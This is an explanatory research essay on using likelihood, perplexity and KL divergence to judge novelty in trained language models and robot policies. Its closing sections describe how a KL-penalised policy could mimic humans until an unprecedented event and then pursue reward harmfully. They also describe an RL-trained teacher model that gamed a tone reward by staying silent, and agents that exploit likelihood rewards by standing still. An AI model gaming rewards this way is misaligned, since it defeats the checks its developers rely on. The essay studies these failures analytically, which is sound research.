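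Responses that are more likely under the base model tend to be correct more often on these problems, but only up to a point. Karan and Du found that accuracy was highest at an intermediate exponent, and they say that maximising likelihood is not necessarily optimal for reasoning.

### Correct solutions with high perplexity

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduces MaxRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate, so an increase from 1% to 2% on one problem counts as much as an increase from 50% to 51% on another. MaxRL gives more weight to problems that the model rarely solves. It approximately maximises the logarithm of the success rate, so the first increase counts about 35 times as much as the second. The approximation improves with the number of attempts per problem during training.

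The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, separately with GRPO and MaxRL, and gave the base model and both trained models 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. The base and GRPO models each solved 23 problems, and the MaxRL model solved 27, including three that neither of the others solved. Compared with the base model, the GRPO model gained one problem and lost another.

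The MaxRL model wrote 15 correct responses to its three exclusive problems. These responses had very high perplexity under both the base model and the GRPO model, much higher than that of 15 incorrect responses written by the base model. The researchers suggest that MaxRL can develop abilities the base model lacks.

Despite the count of solved problems, the true difference between the models on these three problems could be modest. Fifteen correct answers in 12,288 attempts is about one in 820. A base model that solved one of these problems once in 1,400 attempts on average would still have a 5% chance of failing it 4,096 times in a row.

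Guessing could also account for some of the 15 correct responses, since the experiment checks only the final answer. Random guesses among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would produce about 12 successes in 12,288 attempts. The other two models had none, so they were not guessing at random. But a model that gives a wider variety of wrong answers will hit the right one by chance more often. Someone would have to read the 15 solutions to tell whether any were guesses.

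The high perplexity doesn't settle the question either. The two sets of responses differ in correctness, but they also come from different models, and a model's own samples usually have fairly low perplexity under that model. During training, the MaxRL model also wrote longer responses and kept a higher entropy than the GRPO model. Higher entropy raises perplexity, just as lower entropy reduced it for Yue and colleagues' trained model. A better comparison would use the MaxRL model's own wrong answers to the same three problems. If those had equally high perplexity, the cause would probably be the way the model writes.

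MaxRL's coverage across benchmarks is better evidence. The MaxRL model had a higher pass@k than both the base model and the GRPO model in seven of eight combinations of model size and benchmark. This shows that reinforcement learning need not reduce the range of problems a model can solve, though it doesn't establish that the reasoning was new.

#### Unusual reasoning or unusual wording

*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) reports a similar perplexity result. Its method changes a common training penalty that keeps a model close to a reference model. The most successful version loosens the penalty at tokens where the model is very uncertain, on the theory that a solution could often branch there. Its pass@256, averaged over three benchmarks, was 72.9%, compared with 71.4% for GRPO and 70.8% for the base model. These gains are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, which had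 a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points on the AIME problems.

For the perplexity test, Lee and colleagues chose two AIME geometry problems and drew 64 responses from each model. Models trained with SAGE produced more responses with unusually high perplexity under the base model. The researchers take this as a sign that these models could still use rare ways of reasoning. But they do not say that they restricted the test to correct responses, so some of the unusual ones may just have been wrong.

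Lee and colleagues' own analysis of individual tokens also points to a different explanation. They write that a token's negative log-probability mostly reflects rare phrasing or unusual numerical expressions, and reflects little of the structure of the reasoning. Perplexity is calculated from the average of this quantity. If 50 oddly worded tokens each add 2 nats to a solution's total and one new idea adds 10, the wording accounts for 91% of the extra 110 nats. In the token-level studies described earlier, changing the opening word likewise added many nats but had almost no effect on accuracy.

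To separate the two, a researcher could have another model rewrite the solution in the base model's usual style while keeping every step, and then score it again. If the perplexity fell to normal, most of the excess came from the wording. The researcher could also give the base model the key step as a hint. If it could then finish the solution but never found the step unaided in thousands of attempts, training would have added that step.

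Lee and colleagues also counted types of reasoning directly. Proof by contradiction appeared in about 0.7% of the base model's correct AIME solutions, 0.8% of the GRPO model's and 3.3% of the SAGE model's. They identified these proofs by searching for phrases such as "leads to a contradiction", so the counts could also reflect differences in wording. If the counts are accurate, they suggest that training made the models more likely to use an approach that the base model already used occasionally.

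That fits their description of the method, which they say redistributes probability among responses that the base model could already produce. Taken literally, this restricts very little, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability. Their formal analysis therefore counts only correct responses whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as one in 10,000 in their worked example. But a typical 1,000-token response falls far below any such threshold, as the earlier figure of 10⁻⁷⁹ shows. The definition is useful only if it groups all the texts that express the same solution, and deciding which texts those are requires a judgement about reasoning that perplexity cannot provide.

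Another recent claim rests on far fewer attempts. Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, say that a model trained with their method solves problems that the base model and an ordinary GRPO model do not. Their standard evaluation uses eight attempts per problem and reports pass@k only up to k = 4. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time. Their results show better accuracy over a few attempts, which is useful in practice, but they don't show whether the base model could solve the same problems with more attempts.

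### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

If distance from the base model indicated new ability, the model that moved furthest should have gained the most. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning used correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, while reinforcement learning rewarded Qwen3-14B-Base for its own correct answers.

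Supervised fine-tuning moved the model's token probabilities much further from the base model's than reinforcement learning did, both on reasoning problems and on other tasks. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning mainly changed the rank of words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning changed the rank of many words with no bearing on the task.

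The table gives average scores as percentages. The supervised model is the one that imitated the larger model's long reasoning. The other tasks include answering questions in a conversation and following instructions.

| Model | Mathematics | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 |

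The supervised model moved further from the base model and ended up worse on both kinds of task. On tasks needing little reasoning, it scored less than half as high as the base model, so some of that distance came from lost ability.

However, the experiment varied both the training method and the source of the training text. The supervised model learned from a larger model's writing, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own. Much of the extra divergence may therefore come from the larger model's style. Supervised training on the base model's own correct solutions would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of the text.

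Imitating a stronger model can also expand what a model solves, as it did for the model that learned from DeepSeek-R1 in Yue and colleagues' experiment. In the other study, such imitation caused a large shift and serious losses elsewhere. The size of the shift alone would not be enough to tell which outcome had occurred.

### Small open models and the strongest systems

Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the models trained in the other experiments in this section had 14 billion or fewer. Most of the training was also short. The run in which Yue and colleagues saw coverage decline lasted 450 steps, and the MaxRL model solved its extra AIME problems after 1,000 steps. Almost all the problems were mathematical and called for a single written answer.

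Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model. When they increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They also suggest that models might learn more from acting over many turns and receiving feedback from an environment. That suggestion fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose multi-turn agents solved more tasks than their base models even with 128 attempts each.

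The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest current systems, whose developers can train much larger models for longer and on more varied tasks. Outside researchers can't repeat the perplexity test on those systems, because it requires the base model's probability for every token and the developers do not release their base models.

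## Unlikely behaviour, new behaviour and successful generalisation

A low score is evidence of generalisation only if the behaviour was new and worked. Each condition often fails. Some new behaviour also gets an ordinary score, so a researcher who examines only the low-scoring rollouts will miss it.

### Unlikely without being an invention

Sometimes the unlikely behaviour is in the demonstrations. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026), a write-up of the winning entry in a robotics competition, describes a block-stacking task in which the robot must at one stage hold two blocks in the air at once. The robot does this in only one of the 141 demonstrations. A reference model that matched this frequency would give the manoeuvre a log-probability of about −4.9 nats, so a robot that performed it every time would get a low likelihood score even though it was copying a successful demonstration.

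Malfunctions also get low likelihoods. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026), a robot policy learned from demonstrations that followed two groups of paths, but it often took other paths, which the paper calls unwanted or misaligned. If malfunctions like these are more common than useful new behaviour, they will account for most of the low likelihoods. Suppose 100 of a policy's 1,000 rollouts contain a malfunction, 10 contain useful new behaviour, and all 110 get low likelihoods. Only one in 11 of the low-likelihood rollouts then contains useful new behaviour.

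Random-looking behaviour can also have two different causes. *Venture* (2026), a method for training robots to explore, draws eight actions from the policy and measures how widely they vary. In a familiar state, wide variation in a competent policy's actions means that several of them would work, but in an unfamiliar state it is a sign that the policy has not learned how to act. The method therefore calculates novelty, competence and the spread of actions separately. Its measure of competence is the policy's own estimate of how well the task is going, which may be least reliable in new states.

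*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also combines a novelty detector with a measure of how unpredictable the actions are. The detector uses the policy's internal features because anomalies there indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw observations.

Changing the wording of a text is enough to lower its likelihood. A model fitted to proofs in English would give a very low likelihood to a Welsh translation of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, although the idea is more than 2,000 years old.

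*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often unlikely text is inventive. The researchers asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short passages of fiction, some written by people and some by language models. An expression counted as creative if the professional writer found that it was novel, made sense and fitted its context. The researchers calculated each expression's perplexity directly from word sequences in the training text of two open language models, OLMo and OLMo-2.

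Less likely expressions were more often creative, and an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of perplexity nearly doubled the odds. But writers judged only about 9% of the expressions in the top quarter for perplexity to be creative. This is partly because creative expressions are rare. The writers called only about 7% of all expressions novel, so even with a perfect measure, only about 28% of the top quarter would have been creative. The measure also missed many creative expressions, since about a quarter of them had below-average perplexity, including "Even when you're here, you're not here".

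In passages written by the OLMo models, expressions with higher perplexity fitted their context less often, but there was no such relationship in passages written by people. High perplexity may therefore be a stronger sign of poor fit in a model's output than in a person's.

### New without being unlikely

Suppose the demonstrations show one courier walking from home to the station and on to the office, and another walking from the gym to the station and on to the park. A policy then goes from home to the station and on to the park, a route that neither courier took. A reference model that receives only the current location gives the turn towards the park a probability of 0.5, so the new route scores as well as the demonstrated ones. A model that receives the whole route so far could give that turn a much lower probability.

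A longer memory doesn't always make a new sequence unlikely. If demonstrators do four kitchen jobs in random order, there are 24 possible orders, each with a log-probability of about −3.2 nats. At least 14 of these orders are missing from any set of ten recordings, but an accurate model gives them the same probability as the recorded ones.

*Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv, 2026) reports a similar case in a simulated kitchen. Its method found successful runs in which the robot completed at least four subtasks in an uncommon order. Such runs made up about 1% of the original policy's behaviour. A probability of 1% lowers a run's log-probability by 4.6 nats, which is only 0.02 nats per decision over 200 decisions.

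*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how large the gap can be between knowing the parts and producing the sequence. The experiment uses two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the leading digit to the end, so 47210 becomes 72104. The second adds three to the leading digit and drops any carry, so 72104 becomes 02104. Each problem requires two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. A program checks every intermediate string as well as the answer, so a lucky guess is very unlikely to count as correct.

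Qu trained three small language models on each operation separately, without any mixed sequences. All three performed the single operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts at each. With no successes in 9,600 attempts, a model's average success rate is probably below 1 in 3,200. A correct solution to a typical problem would then have a log-probability below about −8 nats. Over 40 tokens, −8 nats is only −0.2 nats per token, or a perplexity of 1.22. Qu did not measure likelihoods, but a perplexity test could therefore fail to flag a sequence that the model almost never produces.

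Reinforcement learning helped only one of the three models, Gemma-3-1B, which went from no successes to succeeding in 47.6% of attempts. Judging by the training logs, this was probably because Gemma already had a few successes to learn from. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. At that rate, it had a 64% chance of solving none of the 150 test problems, so the test was too small to distinguish a rare ability from no ability.

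Training on just 300 worked examples of mixed problems made a large difference. The Qwen3-1.7B model then succeeded in 75.1% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 98.8%. Testing each operation separately can also be misleading. Models that learned the second operation only from mixed examples failed almost every test of it alone, but used it correctly in some complete solutions.

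Qu suggests another test, the handoff curve. The researcher gives the model the first steps of a correct solution, then measures how often it finishes the rest. If success rises sharply after a particular step, the hard part is probably finding that step. These results come from small models and artificial tasks with known parts. In ordinary mathematics, people can divide a solution into steps in many ways, and the result may depend on the division they choose.

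### The running-speed example

Even when behaviour is both new and unlikely, the score doesn't show what kind of generalisation the behaviour would require. Suppose half the demonstrations of a running robot have speeds around 1 metre per second and half around 3, with each group following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2.

A run at 2 metres per second is five standard deviations from both groups, and its log-density is 11.8 nats below that of a run at 1. A run at 4 is five standard deviations from one group and much further from the other, and its log-density is 12.5 nats below that of a run at 1. The difference of 0.7 nats is the logarithm of two, because both groups contribute to the density at 2 and only one contributes at 4. The score therefore hardly separates interpolation (behaviour between the demonstrations) from extrapolation (behaviour beyond them). A robot that stands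 still also scores 12.5 nats below a run at 1.

The size of the drop depends mostly on the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the drops for the runs at 2 and 4 would be only 2.4 and 3.1 nats. A handful of demonstrations at each speed gives a poor estimate of the spread.

Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025) introduce *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations* with almost the same example, a four-legged robot that should learn to run at 2 or 4 metres per second from demonstrations at 1 and 3. Their experiments varied one known factor at a time, such as running speed or where an arm puts an object down, and kept some values out of the demonstrations. They did not use likelihood to measure novelty.

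For a simulated running robot, the demonstrations had target speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second. To test interpolation, the researchers trained the policy on runs at 1, 3 and 5 and checked whether it could produce runs at 2 and 4. To test extrapolation, they trained it on runs at 2 and 4 and checked for runs at 1 and 5. The policy receives a random code meant to control its style. The researchers tried 10 to 50 codes, measured the speed each produced, and recorded the gap between the target and the closest speed, which they call the recovery error. If the target is 5 and the runs have speeds of 2.1, 3.9 and 4.6, the error is 0.4.

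Across the three simulated tasks, with 50 codes, their method had a recovery error 18.3% lower than the next best method's for interpolation and 24.6% lower for extrapolation. For the running robot, however, the methods performed similarly on interpolation. The researchers suggest that gaits differ so much between speeds that interpolating between them is hard. A speed can lie between two demonstrated speeds even if the movement that produces it is not a blend of the demonstrated movements.

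They also report task performance, but as an average over all the codes they tried. The run closest to the target speed may therefore have performed worse than that average. For the running robot, performance is the number of time steps in which it moved forward at all, so sliding forward on its back would count as success. Their table-tennis experiment links novelty to success more directly, because it discards failed strokes before measuring how much the height of the ball varies.

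### Likelihood and success together

In MindGym, agents that scored as more human-like also tended to perform better. For each task and language model, Cao and colleagues ranked the five memory designs by performance and by completeness. Across the 17 tasks with a clearly best action, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.58).

The correlation varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.33. Much of this variation may be chance, because each ranking has only five entries. Random rankings, averaged over three language models, would give a standard deviation of about 0.29. In a related analysis of 18 tasks, leaving out the design without memory lowered the average correlation from 0.41 to 0.31. Part of the correlation therefore arises because memory tends to raise both measures.

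Performance and likelihood rose together in a task about learning risks from experience. Agents with the full history chose the best option 10.9 percentage points more often than agents with only the last six records, and their likelihood score was 0.234 nats higher. In the two-stage planning task, agents with the full history had a likelihood score 0.251 nats higher but reached the best outcome 1.5 percentage points less often. Performance and likelihood also moved in opposite directions in the N-back task, where GPT-5.6 Luna's likelihood score fell when it began to do the task properly.

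Some departures from human behaviour are improvements. In the Iowa gambling task, people drew from the advantageous decks 56% of the time. This rate ranged from 36% to 67% across the reference network's simulated experiments, and reached 91% with one combination of language model and memory design.

Robot researchers have also searched deliberately for likely and unlikely behaviour. In *Imitation-guided Multimodal Policy Generation from Behaviourally Diverse Demonstrations*, Zhu, Kaushik and colleagues (2023) fitted a mixture of bell curves to the states that demonstrators visited, then scored each path by the average likelihood of its states. In one illustration, a familiar path scores 0.78 and an unfamiliar one 0.25. The score ignores the order of the states, so the same path travelled backwards would get the same score.

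Their program made small random changes to policies and kept the best one it found for each combination of regions visited. A user could then search the collection for policies with a high or low likelihood. From 28 demonstrated paths around an obstacle, the program produced about 7,700 policies, and 85% of them reached the goal without a collision. From 40 demonstrations of overtaking on a motorway, it produced about 3,900 policies, and 26% of them succeeded. The researchers do not report separate success rates for likely and unlikely policies, so these figures don't show whether the unlikely ones failed more often.

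Yu and colleagues give more direct evidence that rarity is not enough. Their method steers a robot policy towards actions it seldom produces, adjusts those actions in a simulator until they complete the task, and trains the policy on the adjusted actions. The table shows average results over eight tasks. The last column shows how much the method added to the rarest part of the range of successful behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1.

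| Version | Success rate | Added rare successes |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 77.9% | 0.065 |
| Rare drafts without repair | 77.8% | 0.042 |
| Repair without rare drafts | 85.7% | 0.067 |
| Rare drafts with repair | 88.3% | 0.100 |

Rare drafts alone did not improve the success rate, and they added fewer rare successes than the original policy had. Repair accounted for most of the improvement in success rate. The results vary widely between tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

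### Other measures of departure

The running-speed example helps to compare measures. The last column describes a policy that copies the slower demonstrations and never runs at a speed of 3. The classifier receives equal numbers of runs from the policy and the demonstrators, and every policy's speeds have the same spread as the demonstrators' speeds within each group.

| Measure | Runs at 2 | Runs at 4 | Stands still | Always runs at 1 |
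|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-density, compared with a run at 1 | −11.8 | −12.5 | −12.5 | 0 |
| Distance to the nearest group (m/s) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best classifier's accuracy | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 75% |
| Known factor (speed) | between groups | above both | below both | 3 is missing |
| Task success (moves forward) | yes | yes | no | yes |

Distance to the nearest demonstration is a good way to detect copying. It needs no density model, but the researcher has to decide which differences matter and in what units to measure them. The researcher must compare situations as well as movements, because the movements of a diffusion policy that replays memorised ones stay close to a demonstration even when the scene is strange.

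A classifier can detect that the policy has stopped doing something, because it learns from the demonstrations as well as the rollouts. In the last column, it correctly labels every demonstration at 3, but it can't separate the policy's runs at 1 from the demonstrators'. Its weakness is that it can use any consistent difference to tell the two apart, including a camera setting or a habit of punctuation. Once it reaches 100% accuracy, it also can't distinguish a small departure from a large one.

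Of the measures of departure in the table, only known behavioural factors separated interpolation from extrapolation. Yu and colleagues use several, including where a gripper touches a can and when it releases a tool. These measures are easy to interpret but detect only the kinds of novelty the researcher thought to measure.

Experts can detect novelty that nobody specified beforehand and judge whether it makes sense, but they are slow and they disagree. In the study by Saakyan and colleagues, a writer needed two to three hours for ten passages. Of the 2,783 expressions, 589 were judged novel by at least one writer, but only about 7% of the individual judgements were positive. Three or four writers judged each expression, so most of the 589 were judged novel by only one of them.

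### Controls for a likelihood study

Each of these controls guards against an error described here or in earlier sections:

- Held-out demonstrators show how ordinary behaviour scores. Without them, the high scores of MindGym's constant policies would look like excellent imitation.
- Samples from the reference model test the calibration. In MindGym they scored −0.452, close to the participants' −0.438. Yu and colleagues measure rarity as a percentile among the original policy's own samples, so 10% of new samples should be above the 90th percentile. Only 6% were, which suggests that their scale was somewhat off.
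- A noise-perturbed policy shows how far plain mistakes lower the score. If random choices replaced 10% of the actions sampled from MindGym's reference networks, the average would fall from −0.45 to about −0.52, ignoring any effect on later decisions. A trained policy with the same drop might only be making mistakes.
- Rewordings with the same content show how much of the score depends on style. Without them, the high perplexity of the extra solutions found by the model trained with MaxRL could reflect either new reasoning or unusual wording.
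- A second reference model, fitted from a different random start or with a longer history, shows which scores depend on how the model extrapolates, such as the score for reversing away from a flood. In the courier example, only the model with the longer history could detect the new route.
- Task success should appear beside the score for each rollout. An average success rate can hide the fact that the unusual rollouts were the ones that failed, and the score alone can't separate a robot running at 4 metres per second from one standing still.

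## Policies trained to stay likely

Developers often use the reference model during training as well as afterwards. When they train a language model by reinforcement learning, they commonly penalise it for moving away from the base model. Some robot engineers go further and reward an agent for behaviour to which a model of the demonstrations assigns high probability. A high score after such training partly reflects the training objective, so it is weaker evidence that the policy resembles its demonstrators.

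### The optimum under a penalty

Suppose a policy π writes a response y and earns a reward R(y). The developer maximises the average reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model p, so β is the price of one nat of divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. The derivation sets the slope of the objective to zero for every response, with a constant λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1:

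R(y) − β [log (π(y) / p(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the reference probability times the exponential of reward over the penalty weight, rescaled by a constant Z:

π(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior and the reward plays the part of evidence. Taking logarithms gives the log-likelihood ratio of a response:

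log [π(y) / p(y)] = R(y) / β − log Z

The ratio depends on the response only through its reward. In this example, β is 0.5 and two of the three options have a reward of 1.

| Option | Reference probability | Reward | Trained probability | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 | +0.19 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.03 | −1.81 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.12 | +0.19 |

The most common option and the rarest one have the same ratio because they earn the same reward. Sorting this policy's responses by log-likelihood ratio would sort them by reward, without showing which were unusual. The plain score still separates the two options, at −0.36 nats for the most common and −2.30 nats for the rarest.

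The average divergence also depends on the developer's choice of β. If only the third option earned the reward, the optimal policy's divergence would be 0.41 nats with β at 0.5 and 1.58 nats with β at 0.25. The second policy diverges more only because it chooses the third option more often.

Real training only approximates this optimum. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows that a policy's shortfall on the penalised objective equals β times its divergence from the optimal policy, so a shortfall of 0.1 with β at 0.5 means a divergence of 0.2 nats. The constant Z differs between prompts, so ratios are comparable only within one prompt. In a task with many steps, the simple formula holds exactly only if the environment is deterministic. If an agent bets on a coin toss that pays 1 or 0, the payoff depends on the toss, but the log-likelihood ratio of the agent's action doesn't, because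 it chose before the coin landed. The formula doesn't apply to training methods without a penalty, such as DAPO.

### Picking the best of several samples

A developer can also raise the reward without training by drawing n responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Researchers often state this procedure's divergence from the reference model as log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, that is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats.

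The formula follows from the ranks of the responses. Each possible response has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the reference model's responses with a lower reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that picking the best of n multiplies the probability of a response by n × uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, the best responses become 16 times as likely, and one with the median reward becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n over the selected responses, which gives the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

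*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper limit. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability 0.5, picking the best of 16 almost always yields the better answer. The true divergence is then 0.69 nats, and a larger n cannot raise it above that. The formula is nearly exact when samples seldom repeat, as with long texts. If no response has a probability above one in 100,000, the error for n = 16 is below 0.005 nats.

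The reference model wrote every selected response unaided. A divergence of 1.8 nats can therefore arise without any new behaviour, even though the selected responses beat ordinary ones up to 94% of the time. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a much larger limit for the reverse direction, the reference model's divergence from the selected responses. That limit is n − 1 − log n, or 12.2 nats for n = 16, and it is larger because selection makes low-reward responses extremely rare.

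### Likelihood as the reward

VIPER, the video-likelihood reward that Escontrela and colleagues introduced in 2023, also includes an exploration bonus. They tested it on 28 tasks: 15 simulated-body control tasks, seven Atari games and six robot-arm tasks. Most of the experts that provided demonstrations were programs trained on the true task rewards, and the researchers kept videos of the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 episodes. A planning program produced the robot-arm demonstrations.

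Without any task reward, VIPER came close to the experts at controlling simulated bodies and playing Atari. On the robot-arm tasks it did better than an agent trained on the true reward, which was given only after long sequences of correct actions. The video model also generalised somewhat. The researchers trained one on videos of one robot arm doing 23 tasks and another doing 30, then used it to teach the second arm a task that only the first arm did in the videos.

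Agents' behaviour collapsed without the exploration bonus. The score splits into entropy and divergence, so maximising likelihood alone favours predictable behaviour, and the bonus stands in for the missing entropy term. An agent can also raise its likelihood without attempting the task. If the model judged each frame separately, staying still would be the best strategy on many tasks. Agents trained with a different predictor, which measured the distance between predicted and actual frames, often settled into a fixed pose. Escontrela and colleagues also warn that an agent may come to prefer the situations that are easiest to predict.

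Scoring such an agent with a second video model could show whether it had exploited errors specific to the first, but the second model would probably also assign a high likelihood to standing still.

Later systems used rewards other than plain likelihood. *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that VIPER's reward fell sharply on expert videos it had not been trained on, even though the behaviour in them was just as good. The paper's own method rewards low variety in a model's predictions of the next frame, because these predictions varied less after expert behaviour than after random behaviour. In principle, a motionless scene could also earn a high reward. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead rewards an agent for getting closer to a generated video of the goal.

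*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these rewards with its own, DiTaR. Every agent also received the task's sparse reward and an exploration bonus. The table shows final success rates.

| Added reward | MetaWorld (12 tasks) | ManiSkill (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
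| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% |

Agents performed worse with VIPER's likelihood added than without it. DiTaR's developers ran this comparison and may have tuned their own competing system more carefully, and DiTaR also learned from a much broader collection of videos. But results from the same study suggest a plausible cause, which is that VIPER's reward changes with the camera position and lighting even when the robot's behaviour stays the same. On MetaWorld expert videos, moving the camera changed the reward by 45%, and heavy changes in lighting changed it by 50%.

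DiTaR rewards an increase in how well the video fits its model, so an agent that stays in a familiar position gets no reward. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) penalises stalling directly. Its model predicts how the scene would change if the task were going well, and the predicted change is compared with the actual change in direction and size. If nothing moves when something should, the raw reward is about −0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1.

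### An uncertain model of a trusted agent

A KL penalty is also meant as a safety measure. If people would never take a particular harmful action, a policy that stays close to a model of people should not take it either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this reasoning fails when the model is uncertain about what people would do.

Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. A model can fit people's behaviour well and still give some probability to actions they would never take, like the robot policy that occasionally drove into the wall. Suppose people never press a certain button and the model gives it a probability of 0.5%. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the people.

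The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about its demonstrators and gives shorter ones more weight. For each hypothesis about how people act, there is a variant in which they act the same way until some event E, then pursue maximum reward. The variant's extra length lowers its weight by only a fixed amount. If E has never happened, the data fit both versions equally well, so no amount of data can lower the variant's weight relative to the original.

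If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must give the switch a probability of at least about one in a million. A policy can then behave like people until E happens and maximise reward afterwards, while losing at most 13.9 nats of log-likelihood in total. This limit doesn't grow with the number of later actions, because each one is further evidence for the variant hypothesis. Similarly, a MindGym agent's repetitions made its next repetition more probable. If the policy is deterministic, 1,000 such actions would score at least −0.014 nats per action, higher than most human behaviour would score.

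More demonstrations help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The argument assumes an ideal imitator that is impossible to compute, and real networks may not spread their probability in the same way. It also requires that an unprecedented event with a short description occurs and that the reward is simple to describe. The agent must be capable enough to find a strategy with nearly maximal reward, and that strategy must be harmful. The theorem establishes only that such a policy fits within the penalty, not that training would find it.

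#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the base version of Mixtral, a language model. One copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher, and a copy without that training played the student. The teacher's reward was higher when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive in tone. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

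When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the base model gave more silence a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it managed the same strategy only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it picked the untrained teacher's over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

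Making conversations longer under the same total limit lowered the average divergence per token but did not make silence less frequent, and under a 20-nat limit silence became more frequent. The researchers therefore advise developers to monitor total divergence rather than the per-token average.

They also argue that the base model misrepresents how people behave. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. This is a judgement, not a measurement. Mixtral was trained on many kinds of text, where runs of empty turns may be more common than in real lessons. The experiment also involved no unprecedented event. It supports the narrower claim that a policy can use part of its budget once to enter a simple pattern and then use almost none to continue it.

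#### A more cautious reference model

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If three such hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.001, the pessimistic imitator uses 0.001. With high probability, a policy that stays within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the real demonstrator. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and they are reluctant to rely on a small ensemble of models where errors could be catastrophic.

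The argument appears to have drawn no detailed published reply. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model cautious instead of the imitator. With an ordinary learned reward, removing the KL penalty produced a poor policy that diverged far from the reference model, but with a pessimistic reward, the policy trained without the penalty did better than the one trained with it. A large divergence therefore does not always mean that a policy has exploited a flawed reward.

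### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

The usual penalty compares the policies' actions in a given situation, so, like an action score, it can miss small differences in action that add up to a large difference in outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose policy is trained on a reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policy gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

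Their alternative penalises divergence between the two policies' distributions of states and actions over a whole run. They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which averages the ratio of the two frequencies instead of its logarithm and then subtracts 1. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a state where the base policy spends 0.1%, that state adds 0.46 to the KL divergence and about 10 to the χ² divergence. If the base policy spends only a millionth of its time there, the state adds 1.15 to the KL divergence and about 10,000 to the χ² divergence.

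With this penalty, the true reward is guaranteed to improve if the flawed reward rises by more than √((1 − r²) × χ²) standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. If r is 0.8 and the χ² divergence is 1, the required rise is 0.6 standard deviations. The researchers prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a guarantee.

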